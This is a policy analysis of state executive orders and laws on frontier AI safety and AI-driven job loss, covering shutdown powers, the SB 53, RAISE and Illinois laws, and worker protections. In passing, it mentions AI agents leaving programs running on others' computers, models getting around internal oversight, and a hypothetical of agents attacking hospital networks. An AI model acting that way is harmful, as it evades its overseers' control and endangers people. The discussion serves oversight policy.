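California Governor Gavin Newsom has used executive orders and expert groups several times to prepare for AI policy. On September 6, 2023, he signed Executive Order N-12-23, which told state agencies to work out how to use generative AI safely and to identify its risks. The agencies then wrote guidelines for purchasing AI tools and for judging how they affect vulnerable communities, and set up staff training and pilot projects. This work gave officials some experience with the technology, but most of it concerned the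 state's own use of AI and barely addressed what a developer should have to do before releasing a powerful model.

The California Legislature passed SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, in 2024. An Assembly committee analysis lists the bill's main requirements for frontier developers: safety protocols before training, the ability to shut a model down, risk assessments, and safeguards subject to outside audits. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, whatever their use. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

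Along with the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to study the subject. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Nine months later the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which favored transparency from developers, outside assessment, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents, but endorsed no particular bill.

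Wiener was already working on SB 53, which began as a narrower bill on whistleblowers and public computing. After the report came out, he added requirements for developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. The timing of the amendments is good evidence that the experts influenced the law. They didn't get everything, since an audit requirement was removed before the final vote and the law contains no shutdown requirement.

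A governor can invite experts to write a report without an executive order, as Newsom did with the 2024 group. N-9-26 added a deadline and required a state agency to produce the recommendations, which makes it harder for officials to let the project stall. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described the order as reviving parts of the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

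### The November 2026 report

On September 23, Newsom's office named four outside advisers in *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026):

- Jason Goldman, an early product leader at Google and Twitter who later became the first White House chief digital officer
- Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI alignment and the design of regulation
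- Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a former acting director of the White House science office
- Rob Reich, a Stanford professor and former adviser to the US AI Safety Institute

None of the advisers' official biographies lists a current post at an AI developer. The Government Operations Agency wrote the 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with them and the state's Office of Emergency Services. The advisers had less than eight weeks between their announcement and the deadline, which is short for a study that has to judge whether untested measures would work. The 2025 group had about nine months.

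The governor's office published the report on November 18 and summarized it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agency went further than the four subjects in the order, which it could do because Newsom had asked for advice on "at least" those. Its main proposals are:

- **Baseline standards.** The state would set minimum safety standards for all AI companies. Independent bodies would test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
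- **Emergency shutdown.** Companies would have to prepare verified protocols for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- **Incident reporting.** Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incidents.
- **A cap on recursive self-improvement.** The state could limit the development and use of AI that designs its own successor without human input.

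The first proposal would change SB 53 most, because state standards would set a minimum for developers' safety frameworks. Under that law, developers largely write their own frameworks and then have to follow them, so a developer with low standards can comply.

Newsom had asked whether such measures were technically feasible. The agency's answer on shutdown was to require each company to design its own protocol and have outsiders verify it. This is sensible because the engineering varies with how a company runs its models, and a single state design would soon be out of date.

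In the Fable 5 episode in June, Anthropic switched off both models on the evening the Commerce Department's letter arrived, which shows that a developer can stop serving a hosted model within hours. But closing customers' accounts does not stop the copies that the company's own staff use, and the recent incidents happened in developers' testing environments. A useful protocol would have to cover those copies too, and deal with anything an agent had already done elsewhere, such as leaving programs running on someone else's computers.

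Developers can't access some copies of their models, such as the Anthropic models that the military has installed. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A kill switch is therefore feasible for most commercial use of closed models, harder for models inside a lab, and close to impossible for open-weight models after release.

### Objections and replies

Critics of California's plans can reuse an argument made against SB 1047. Li argued in 2024 that a kill switch would discourage open-source work, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that its developer might have to delete. The final text of SB 1047 largely addressed this concern by limiting the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. A new law could include the same limit, but it would then not cover copies of a dangerous open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

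OpenAI made a different argument against SB 1047, that frontier AI rules should come from the federal government. California responds that Congress has not passed any. In the report's release, the state calls on Congress and Trump to adopt its framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling". Federal legislators may prefer to limit state rules instead. According to Newsweek, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would, for three years, preempt state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, though nobody has formally introduced it. The industry is less united than it was in 2024, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wrote in December 2026 that governments will need to define "the safe frontier" for AI development in law in 2027.

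Developers have practical reasons to dislike auditors in their labs. Each additional person with access to a model's weights could steal or leak them, and auditors who move between companies could carry trade secrets with them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at power plants since the 1970s, so a dangerous industry can operate with outsiders on site. But those inspectors work for the government, while California's verification organizations would be private bodies. If developers choose and pay them, the organizations will be tempted to be lenient with their customers, as credit rating agencies were with mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Strict rules on independence would reduce this problem, and having the state assign verifiers to companies would reduce it more.

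The cap on recursive self-improvement is the hardest proposal to turn into workable law. The release defines such self-improvement as a model designing its successor "without human input". AI already writes most of the code at leading labs, but people still make many of the decisions, so a company could escape the definition by having an employee approve each step without reading it. A limit on the computing power a lab may devote to automated research would be easier to measure, but the state would need access to the company's records to enforce it. A cap on research is also easier to evade than a rule on sales, because a company would lose less by moving one research project to another state than by giving up the California market.

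The main civil liberties worry is that officials could use a shutdown power to silence a tool that millions of people use to write, learn and organize. California faced a similar issue in August 2011, when BART, the Bay Area's subway operator, cut cell service in some stations to prevent a protest, and civil liberties groups objected strongly. Two years later the Legislature passed a law that generally requires officials to get a court order before interrupting phone service for public safety. If someone is in immediate danger of death and there is no time to see a judge, officials may act first but must ordinarily apply for an order within six hours.

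That law does not cover AI models, but the Legislature could pass a nearly identical one that does. Officials could stop a model quickly and would then have to show a judge their evidence. Developers would get the prompt hearing that Anthropic did not get over Fable 5.

The report also has many supporters. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) quotes Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer whose analysis of Trump's preemption order appears above, as calling the report "excellent" and tightly focused. Bullock also said it includes a ban on recursive self-improvement, which goes further than the "power to cap" in the governor's summary. These reactions come from press releases by the governor's office, which had no reason to seek out criticism.

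### The order planned for December and the next governor

On December 1, Newsom announced that he would sign another order the following week. According to *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost, the order would let agencies "fast-track their administrative work" for safety laws that he thought could pass within months. As of December 8, there was no public indication that he had signed it.

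An order of this kind lets agencies do some useful work before a bill passes, such as assigning staff, studying other regulators and drafting rules. They can't adopt those rules or spend new money on them until the Legislature acts. If the final law differs from the draft bills, they will have to redo part of the work.

California's new Legislature was sworn in on December 7 and introduced its first bills that day. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) lists proposals for a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards, stronger human oversight and emergency shutdown plans. One of the bills, Senator Josh Becker's Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would require transparency from frontier developers and limit their use of computing resources (White, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, 2026). Becker presented it with the state's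 attorney general, Rob Bonta.

Newsom deserves only part of the credit for the bills. In October, before the report came out, Becker had announced a bill on pacing AI development. *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* (Leathley, 2026) reported that legislators also questioned AI executives at a hearing that month.

Newsom wants the Legislature to pass the bills in a special session so that they take effect sooner. Under the state constitution, an ordinary law passed in a special session takes effect on the 91st day after the session ends, while one passed in the regular 2027 session would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. In either kind of session, a bill passed as an urgency statute by two-thirds of each house can take effect immediately.

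Becerra will probably decide whether to call one. He has called the November report "a starting point that I will build on", as Lost Coast Outpost reported, and promised quick legislation on safety standards, outside verification, incident reporting and a state power to shut models down. That list did not include a cap on recursive self-improvement. In *Artificial Intelligence*, his campaign also promises a process that considers industry's views without letting industry capture it, and firm guardrails against AI that operates beyond human oversight. He and Newsom appear to agree on shutdown and verification, so he has little reason to revoke N-9-26.

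### Could a governor shut down a dangerous model today?

Suppose agents running on a frontier model start breaking into hospital networks across California, and the developer can't or won't stop them. The governor could immediately tell state agencies to stop using the model, but would need to invoke the California Emergency Services Act to order the developer to switch the model off. Newsom did not invoke that law in N-9-26.

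Under the act, the governor must first find that a state of emergency exists, meaning conditions of disaster or "extreme peril to the safety of persons and property within the state". The act lists examples, including fire, flood, epidemic and cyberterrorism, and adds "other conditions". The emergency must also be, or be likely to become, too large for any single city or county to handle.

The governor then proclaims the emergency, either at the request of local officials or after finding that local authorities can't cope. In the area covered by the proclamation, the governor may exercise "all police power vested in the state", the state's general power to protect public health and safety. Orders issued under this power have the force of law. Anyone who willfully disobeys one commits a misdemeanor, with a fine of up to $1,000 and up to six months in jail. The fine is too small to matter to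 an AI company, but its executives would worry about jail, and the state could also ask a court for an injunction.

California courts have read these powers broadly. In *California Correctional Peace Officers' Association v. Schwarzenegger* (2008), an appeals court accepted that overcrowded prisons could be an emergency, although prisons are not on the act's list and the state had let the overcrowding build up for years.

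The leading case on the orders themselves is *Newsom v. Superior Court* (2021). During the COVID-19 pandemic, Governor Newsom changed some voting procedures for the November 2020 election. Two Republican legislators, James Gallagher and Kevin Kiley, sued, and a trial judge ruled that the California Emergency Services Act did not let a governor make or amend law. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that the act lets the governor issue orders with a legislative character in an emergency. It found this delegation of power constitutional because the Legislature had set the act's purpose and kept safeguards. The governor must end an emergency as soon as conditions allow, and the Legislature can end it by resolution at any time.

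These safeguards are weaker than they sound, since they allowed California's pandemic emergency to last almost three years. *Newsom v. Superior Court* concerned elections, which the state runs, rather than a private company's product. But the governor had used the same act to close private businesses in 2020, and most legal challenges to those closures failed.

In the hospital example, the governor would have a strong case. An attack on hospitals in several counties puts lives in danger and is too big for one county to handle. A court might hesitate to call it "cyberterrorism" if no human terrorist carried it out, but the "other conditions" would cover it. An order to stop the model until the developer had fixed the problem would directly address the danger.

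The case is much weaker if no attack has happened. For example, independent testers might warn that a model due for release next week could help an amateur make a pathogen. The governor could argue that an emergency can exist before any harm occurs, because the act's list includes an earthquake prediction. The developer could reply that the Legislature had to list earthquake predictions expressly because forecasts normally don't count. A court would be more likely to accept an emergency based on a specific, tested ability to cause mass casualties than one based on a general fear of powerful AI.

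A governor needs the Legislature to put a permanent cap on recursive self-improvement. Emergency powers are a poor basis for one because the act requires emergencies to end, and a cap is meant to stay in place for as long as the technology is dangerous.

Federal law limits all these orders. The First Amendment still applies in an emergency, and in *Tandon v. Newsom* (2021) the Supreme Court relied on it to block California's pandemic limits on religious gatherings in homes. A shutdown stops harmless uses of a model along with dangerous ones, so an order that lasted long after the immediate danger would be vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. A governor also can't interfere with copies of a model that the federal government runs for its own purposes.

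The act also applies only within California, while many of the computers that run frontier models are in other states. According to N-9-26, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so a governor could address an order to managers and engineers there. But the order would also stop service to customers in other states. In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christie's* (2015), the Ninth Circuit struck down a California rule that required residents to pay artists a royalty on art sold outside the state, because it regulated out-of-state sales. The Supreme Court's later decision in the pork case may have weakened that precedent, and stopping a dangerous model at its source is easier to justify than requiring royalties on out-of-state art sales. If a developer has no presence in California, the governor could at most restrict use of its model within the state.

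A governor could therefore probably order a California developer to shut down a model that was causing a disaster, for as long as the disaster lasted. The order would work only if the developer had a reliable way to shut the model down, and no California statute yet requires developers to have one.

### What other governors have ordered

Most AI orders from governors deal with the state government's own use of AI. In September 2023 Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, set principles for agencies' use of generative AI and created a board to oversee it. Oregon's Tina Kotek set up an advisory council that November, and in January 2024 Washington's Jay Inslee ordered guidelines for agencies that buy or use generative AI. California's N-12-23 is the same kind of order. These orders affect developers only as suppliers to the state.

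A second group of orders concerns data centers. *Governors take major actions on AI* (Teale, 2026) describes an order by Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, that tightens standards for them. Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers, so strict standards there could raise a developer's costs or slow its expansion. But a data center can meet every standard for noise, water and power and still run an unsafe model.

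Governors have come closest to acting against a particular developer with bans on DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose chatbot became popular in early 2025. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia, Spanberger's predecessor, barred DeepSeek from state devices and networks by executive order in February 2025, citing security and privacy. The order did not require the company to change its model, and Virginians could still use the chatbot on their own phones.

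## Orders meant to protect workers from AI

Newsom has also used an executive order to prepare for job losses from AI. *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026), which he signed on May 21, contains 14 items. Nearly all of them direct state agencies to study a problem, draw up a plan or promote an existing program, and none requires private employers to do anything.

Statutes set most of the terms of private employment. In California they fix the minimum wage, overtime pay and the notice that workers get before a mass layoff. Newsom declared no emergency that might have let him override those statutes.

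### What N-6-26 requires

| Main tasks for state agencies | Deadline in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Review academic research on AI and California's labor market, including early warning signs | August 19 |
| Launch a dashboard based on unemployment insurance data | August 19 |
| Review how collective bargaining deals with AI | October 15 |
| Check that training programs prepare people for growing occupations | October 15 |
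| Recommend changes to the state's WARN Act, which requires notice of mass layoffs | November 17 |
| Review severance pay, company stock and other support for displaced workers | November 17 |
| Plan how to get more people into employment insurance programs such as work sharing | November 17 |

California already has a work sharing program, in which a company cuts its employees' hours instead of laying some of them off, and the state replaces part of the lost pay. A worker whose hours fall by 20 percent gets 20 percent of the weekly unemployment benefit, which is at most $90 because the full benefit is capped at $450. Agencies can promote this program without a new law. But California does not require private companies to pay severance, so the review can lead to a severance standard only if the Legislature passes one.

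The governor's office also announced that the state would explore "universal basic capital concepts" (*Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order to prepare workers and businesses*, 2026). Universal basic capital usually means giving everyone a stake in investments, so that they share in AI's profits even if it reduces their wages. The order does not use the phrase. Its closest provisions are support for employee-owned companies and a study of ways to steer AI toward the public good, which may include "voluntary or mandatory programs" that use part of AI companies' revenue. A mandatory program would probably be a tax, and a state tax increase in California needs a two-thirds vote in each house of the Legislature.

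Newsom's power is limited even in the public sector. In the order, he directs state agencies but only asks universities to expand job training. The state constitution puts the University of California under its own board of regents, which the governor can't command.

By early December, the dashboard was the only result in the table known to be public. Others may exist, because the order directs agencies to send their reviews to the governor but does not require publication.

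### What the dashboard found

The state launched the dashboard on June 25, almost eight weeks early, according to *California becomes the first state to launch a tool to monitor* (Governor of California, 2026). The California Policy Lab, a University of California research institute, built it with the department that pays unemployment benefits.

People who claim benefits choose their last occupation from a list. The dashboard scores each occupation by its exposure to AI, which is roughly the share of its tasks that a worker could do in half the time or less with a language model. Customer service representatives and software developers are in the most exposed quarter, while truck drivers and nursing assistants are in the least exposed. As a check, the researchers also used a measure based on the tasks people actually give to Anthropic's Claude.

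In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide surge in unemployment claims from occupations exposed to AI through May 2026. The most exposed group filed 30.3 percent of claims in 2023–25, up from 27.8 percent in 2017–19, but the increase was not statistically significant. Claims did rise among college graduates in highly exposed jobs, and among exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area and in technology industries.

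AI may not have caused those increases, since technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and later cut back. The researchers add that increases lasting into 2025 and 2026 are harder to explain without AI. They also checked whether their method could detect AI-related layoffs. Claims from highly exposed workers jumped after large layoff announcements that plausibly involved AI, so the lack of a statewide rise is reasonably good evidence that AI had not yet caused mass layoffs across California.

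Newsom ordered a dashboard "showing AI's impacts on employment", but this dashboard can't fully show them, because a worker's occupation does not reveal why the employer cut the job. It also leaves out people who were never hired. A new graduate without enough past earnings can't claim unemployment benefits, so AI could eliminate many entry-level jobs without changing the dashboard.

### Forty layoffs a month

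California's WARN Act, or Cal-WARN, covers workplaces that have employed at least 75 people in the past year. Their employers must give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people within any 30-day period. GovBuddy's copy of *SB 951* (2026) includes these current definitions.

Suppose a company with 400 employees at one site uses AI to take over work in several departments. It lays off 40 people on October 1, another 40 on November 1 and another 40 on December 1. The company has laid off 120 people, but no more than 40 in any 30-day period, so it never has to give notice under Cal-WARN.

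The federal WARN Act partly addresses this by adding up layoffs over 90 days unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. But a mass layoff under the Act must usually include at least 50 people and at least 33 percent of the site's workers, and 120 is only 30 percent of 400. If the site had 300 workers, the same cuts would come to 40 percent and the company would have to give notice.

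California could close the gap by counting layoffs over 90 days without the percentage test. The November cuts would then take the company's total past 50. The state's labor agency may well have recommended such a change in November, but only the Legislature can adopt it, because the 30-day period is in the statute. A Reuters (2026) commentary notes that AI may displace many workers through changes that don't fit Cal-WARN's triggers. For example, a company that leaves jobs empty when people quit has not laid anyone off.

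### New York's question about automation

An agency can sometimes use an existing statute to collect more information. New York's WARN Act lets the state labor commissioner write rules to carry it out. In March 2025, after Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan, the state's Department of Labor began asking employers on its layoff-notice form whether automation was a reason for the job losses. An employer that answers yes has to identify the technology, such as AI or robots.

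In nearly a year, no employer answered yes, though Amazon and Goldman Sachs were among those that filed notices. Yet companies around the country were publicly attributing layoffs to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted 54,694 such job cuts by the end of November 2025. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that a year later the firm's count for 2026 had reached 142,393, or 21 percent of all announced cuts.

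Employers have reasons to give different answers to different audiences. Investors may like to hear that AI is making a company more efficient, while citing AI on a state form can bring bad publicity and no reward. The cause of a layoff is also often unclear. If managers reorganize a department because AI has made some of its work faster, they can honestly blame the reorganization. New York's blank forms are therefore poor evidence that AI is not eliminating jobs, and the public announcements probably overstate how many it has eliminated.

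The question also applies only when the statute already requires a notice. New York's legislature, not its labor department, set the layoff size that triggers a notice and the 90 days of warning that workers get.

### The workplace laws of September 2026

California's unions wanted binding rules, but Newsom had vetoed one such bill, SB 7, in October 2025. The "No Robo Bosses Act" would have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems to decide on hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, Law360 reported. Newsom objected that the notices would burden even businesses that used harmless tools.

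State senator Jerry McNerney tried again in February 2026 with SB 947. According to The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026), the new bill dropped SB 7's requirement to notify people before using AI in such decisions, "in a nod to Newsom". He signed it on September 30 with three other bills that unions supported:

| Law | What it requires of employers |
|---|---|
| SB 947 | Do not discipline or dismiss a worker on the basis of an automated system alone |
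| SB 951 | If AI or automation is a substantial cause of a mass layoff, give the details in the Cal-WARN notice |
| AB 1331 | Follow limits on surveillance tools, including a general ban on monitoring workplace bathrooms |
| AB 1883 | Do not use surveillance tools for certain purposes |

If an employer relies mainly on an automated system's output to dismiss a worker, GovBuddy's copy of *SB 947* (2026) requires a person to check the decision against other information, such as personnel files or the employee's work. If the reviewer can't confirm the output, the employer can't use it. The employer must also tell the worker afterward that it relied mainly on an automated system, and describe the worker's own data on request. In a legal dispute, once someone proves that the employer used such a system, the employer must show that it followed these rules or did not rely mainly on the system. This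 burden of proof helps workers, who rarely know how a company's software reached a decision.

But the penalty under SB 947 is only $500 per violation, and the law does not cover hiring or promotion. The original bill would also have let workers or their unions sue for damages, according to Fisher Phillips' *California bills would require human review of AI firings*. The signed text gives enforcement to the labor commissioner and public prosecutors, though workers may be able to seek the state's penalties under a separate California statute. The law takes effect on July 1, 2027.

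Under SB 951, a notice must identify the jobs lost to AI, the tasks AI will take over and the type of system. The state will publish summaries every quarter. Unlike New York's question, SB 951 gives the state a clear statutory basis for disputing an employer's answer, but the employer still initially decides whether AI was a "substantial" cause.

SB 951 lost much more than SB 947 did before it passed. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), a record of the bill's successive drafts, includes four protections that legislators removed:

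- 90 days' notice of job losses caused by AI
- a trigger of 25 workers or 25 percent of the workforce, whichever was less
- a right for displaced workers to bid first on the company's other jobs
- notice to the state when a company permanently stops hiring for a position because of AI

The state will instead write a report on AI and hiring by January 2028. The law firm Littler notes in *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* that Cal-WARN's thresholds, notice period and penalties stayed the same. The 25-worker trigger would have required the company in the example to give notice of each round of 40 layoffs, but under the law Newsom signed it still gives no notice and so never has to mention AI.

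The two surveillance laws deal with how employers monitor current workers. AB 1883 defines surveillance tools to include video, location tracking and continuous time tracking. It also addresses "neural data", meaning measurements of a worker's nervous system. Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance of employees* describes the bill as extending to newer kinds of neurotechnology.

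On the evening of September 30, CalMatters' *On AI, Newsom gives labor only some of what it demanded* (2026) reported that Newsom had not yet acted on several other union-backed bills. The next morning the headline read *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). "Most" overstates what labor got on SB 951, though it may be fair as a count of bills.

### The governor as an employer

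A governor has more direct power over state workers. An order could tell agencies to retrain employees before replacing them with AI, or to have a person review every dismissal that software recommends. N-6-26 does neither, but SB 947 will apply to state agencies as employers from July 2027.

Newsom has used this power on other subjects. In March 2025 he ordered state employees to work in the office at least four days a week, which he could not have required of a private company's staff. But state workers have a statutory right to bargain over working conditions, and several unions negotiated a one-year delay.

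*Professional Engineers v. Schwarzenegger* (2010) sets a firmer limit. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger had ordered state employees to take two unpaid days off each month during a budget crisis. The California Supreme Court held that he had no power to do this alone, and upheld the unpaid days only because the Legislature had later approved them in a budget law. A governor who wanted to cut state workers' hours because AI could do part of their work would face the same problem. A promise not to lay anyone off would be easier to defend, but the Legislature would still decide how much to spend on salaries.

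### Federal orders on AI and jobs

Biden's October 2023 order had a section on workers that resembled N-6-26. It called for a report on AI's effects on the labor market, another on how well federal programs could support displaced workers, and a set of best practices for employers. The Labor Department published principles in May 2024 and more detailed advice that October. This guidance was not legally binding. It encouraged employers to consult workers before introducing AI, be open about monitoring, and retrain people whose jobs changed.

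The department also issued guidance on wages, which had more legal force behind it because it interpreted an existing statute. It warned employers that they must pay for all hours worked, even if software that tracks keystrokes counts an employee as idle. When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, the wage statute did not change, so an employer that underpays workers because of faulty tracking software can still lose in court. The voluntary principles, which were not based on a statute, lost the administration's support.

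Trump's orders have focused on skills. On April 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14277, which created a task force on AI education, started a national AI competition for students and told the Labor Department to expand AI apprenticeships. Another order that day called for a plan to reach one million new apprentices a year. In August 2025, the Labor Department encouraged states to spend federal job-training grants on AI literacy. N-6-26 relies partly on the same grants, directing California officials to help local boards use them for AI training. Both governments can do this by order because Congress has already provided the grants and allowed their use for training.

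### Federal limits on state protections

A state legislature can do far more for private workers than a governor can, but federal law restricts legislatures too. The National Labor Relations Act governs union organizing and bargaining at most private companies. Under *San Diego Building Trades Council v. Garmon* (1959), states generally can't regulate conduct that the act even arguably protects or prohibits. They also can't restrict bargaining tactics that Congress meant to leave to employers and unions. In *Golden State Transit v. Los Angeles* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that the city couldn't make a taxi company's franchise depend on settling a strike.

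California therefore probably can't require a private company to reach a deal with its union before it introduces AI. But it can set minimum standards for union and nonunion workers alike, as the Court held in *Metropolitan Life v. Massachusetts* (1985). SB 947's rule on human review is such a standard. The federal act does not cover state employees, so California can give its own workers' unions a say over AI.

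State severance rules can also conflict with the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law on pensions and other job benefits, which overrides state laws that relate to an employee benefit plan. In *Fort Halifax Packing v. Coyne* (1987), a poultry company challenged a Maine law that required employers closing a large plant to pay workers one week's wages for every year of service, if they had been there at least three years. The Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4. The majority reasoned that a one-time payment after a single event needs no ongoing administration, so it is not a plan. The Court also rejected the company's claim that federal labor law overrode the rule.

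California could probably copy Maine's formula for mass layoffs. An employee with ten years of service would get ten weeks' pay, and the company would only have to calculate the amount and pay it. A law that gave severance only to people replaced by AI, whenever that happened, would require the company to investigate the cause of each dismissal, keep records and handle disputes for years, which looks much more like running a plan. In *Simas v. Quaker Fabric* (1993), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law requiring severance after corporate takeovers, largely because employers had to judge individual workers' eligibility over a long period. A severance law is therefore less likely to be struck down if it covers every large layoff than if it singles out AI.

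ERISA is less of an obstacle to universal basic capital, at least if the state runs the accounts. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit upheld CalSavers, a retirement savings program for workers whose employers offer no plan, because the state, rather than the employer, administers it.

### Whether the orders help workers

Union leaders judge Newsom mainly by the laws he signs. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, said in the governor's statement that the four September laws showed the country how to "begin to put guardrails on AI at work". Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes welcomed N-6-26 but also used her statement on it to argue for her own bill, SB 951, which would warn workers of layoffs in advance and provide data to the state.

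*California Governor Aims to Soften AI's Impact on Workers*, from the employers' law firm Fisher Phillips, suggested that businesses could use the order to ask legislators to delay SB 951 until the labor agency finished its advice on the WARN Act in November. There is a reasonable case for studying a problem before legislating on it, and the dashboard had shown no statewide surge in claims. But the argument also shows how ordering a study can weaken the push for a law. The Legislature passed SB 951 on August 31 without waiting, though by then it had removed the parts that would have cost employers most. The California Hospital Association and other groups had opposed the version with 90 days' notice.

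Ben Hyman, one of the economists behind the dashboard, told Route Fifty that the findings were "an early signal, not a call for any particular policy response" (*California has started to track AI-related job loss*, 2026). The data are still the clearest benefit of N-6-26 so far, because if claims from exposed workers start to climb, officials can see within weeks which regions and industries need help.

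The evidence for the order's training measures is weaker. In a large randomized evaluation of federal job programs in the 2010s, access to money for training did not raise people's earnings over the next 30 months, but one-on-one help from employment counselors did. Agencies can also expand counseling under existing law if they have the staff. Longer notice before a layoff has good support from research in Sweden, where workers entitled to more notice spent less time out of work. California would have to amend Cal-WARN again to require longer notice.

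## What a statute can do that an order cannot

In California, only the Legislature can lengthen the notice that workers get before a layoff. Lasting duties on the developers of frontier models also require a statute. Three states now have laws that impose such duties, and a new governor can't revoke them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later.

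### The three state laws

The laws share most of their definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was also the general threshold in Biden's order. The total includes later training, so if a company uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations to first train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the laws apply. The heaviest duties fall on "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting affiliates.

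| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | From January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From January 1, 2028 |
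| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion in property. The full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including theft of model weights and models that get around oversight inside the company. The developer must also publish a report with each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

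Under SB 53, a developer largely decides what goes into its framework, but it breaks the law if it departs from that framework or misleads the public about it. Legal force of this kind is the main thing the White House accord lacks. A company can be fined for breaking a promise in its California framework, but it has probably broken no law if it breaks the same promise in the accord.

Illinois adds an outside audit. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor may see unredacted documents but can't have a financial interest in the developer or accept a fee that depends on the result. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. The accord's auditors, by contrast, report only to the company. A California Assembly analysis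 describes a version of SB 53 that would also have required audits, starting in 2030.

Few companies have to comply so far. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models are above the threshold and gives projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The laws apply to developers based elsewhere if people in the three states can use their models. Illinois lawmakers estimated that these states make up roughly 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid all three.

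### Money, lawsuits and the power to stop a model

A statute can fund its own enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* creates an office in the state's financial regulator and charges large developers for the office's full costs. Illinois also charges large developers. Neither a president nor a governor can impose such a charge by order. But legislatures also pass mandates without funding them. SB 53's plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, have no effect until a later law funds them.

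Statutes can also create rights to sue, though these three create few. Only the state attorney general can seek the main fines, and a person harmed by an unreported incident can't sue for the failure to report it. The exception is for whistleblowers under SB 53, which lets an employee who suffers retaliation for warning the authorities sue and recover legal fees. Once the employee shows that the warning contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same anyway. A governor could protect state employees this way by order, but not the employees of a private laboratory.

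This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing it. "Illusion" is a little strong, because an older California law still protects other employees who report a violation. That older law does less for an engineer outside the safety team who sees something dangerous but legal.

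None of the three laws lets officials stop a release or switch a model off. New York and Illinois come closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mostly covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, and neither state requires a safety test for it. In each state, a company that never files faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus its unpaid share of the cost of running the program. The Paypers reported in November 2026 that New York had opened registration.

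The fines are small partly because legislators reduced them. SB 53's maximum penalty was cut from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of that bill to technology industry lobbying. New York's original bill allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. The original bill also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version does not. Developers below the $500 million line must also report incidents, but both states' fines apply only to large developers.

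A statute lasts longer than an order, but it can still be changed. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would revise it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the revised version in March 2026, nine months before any of it took effect.

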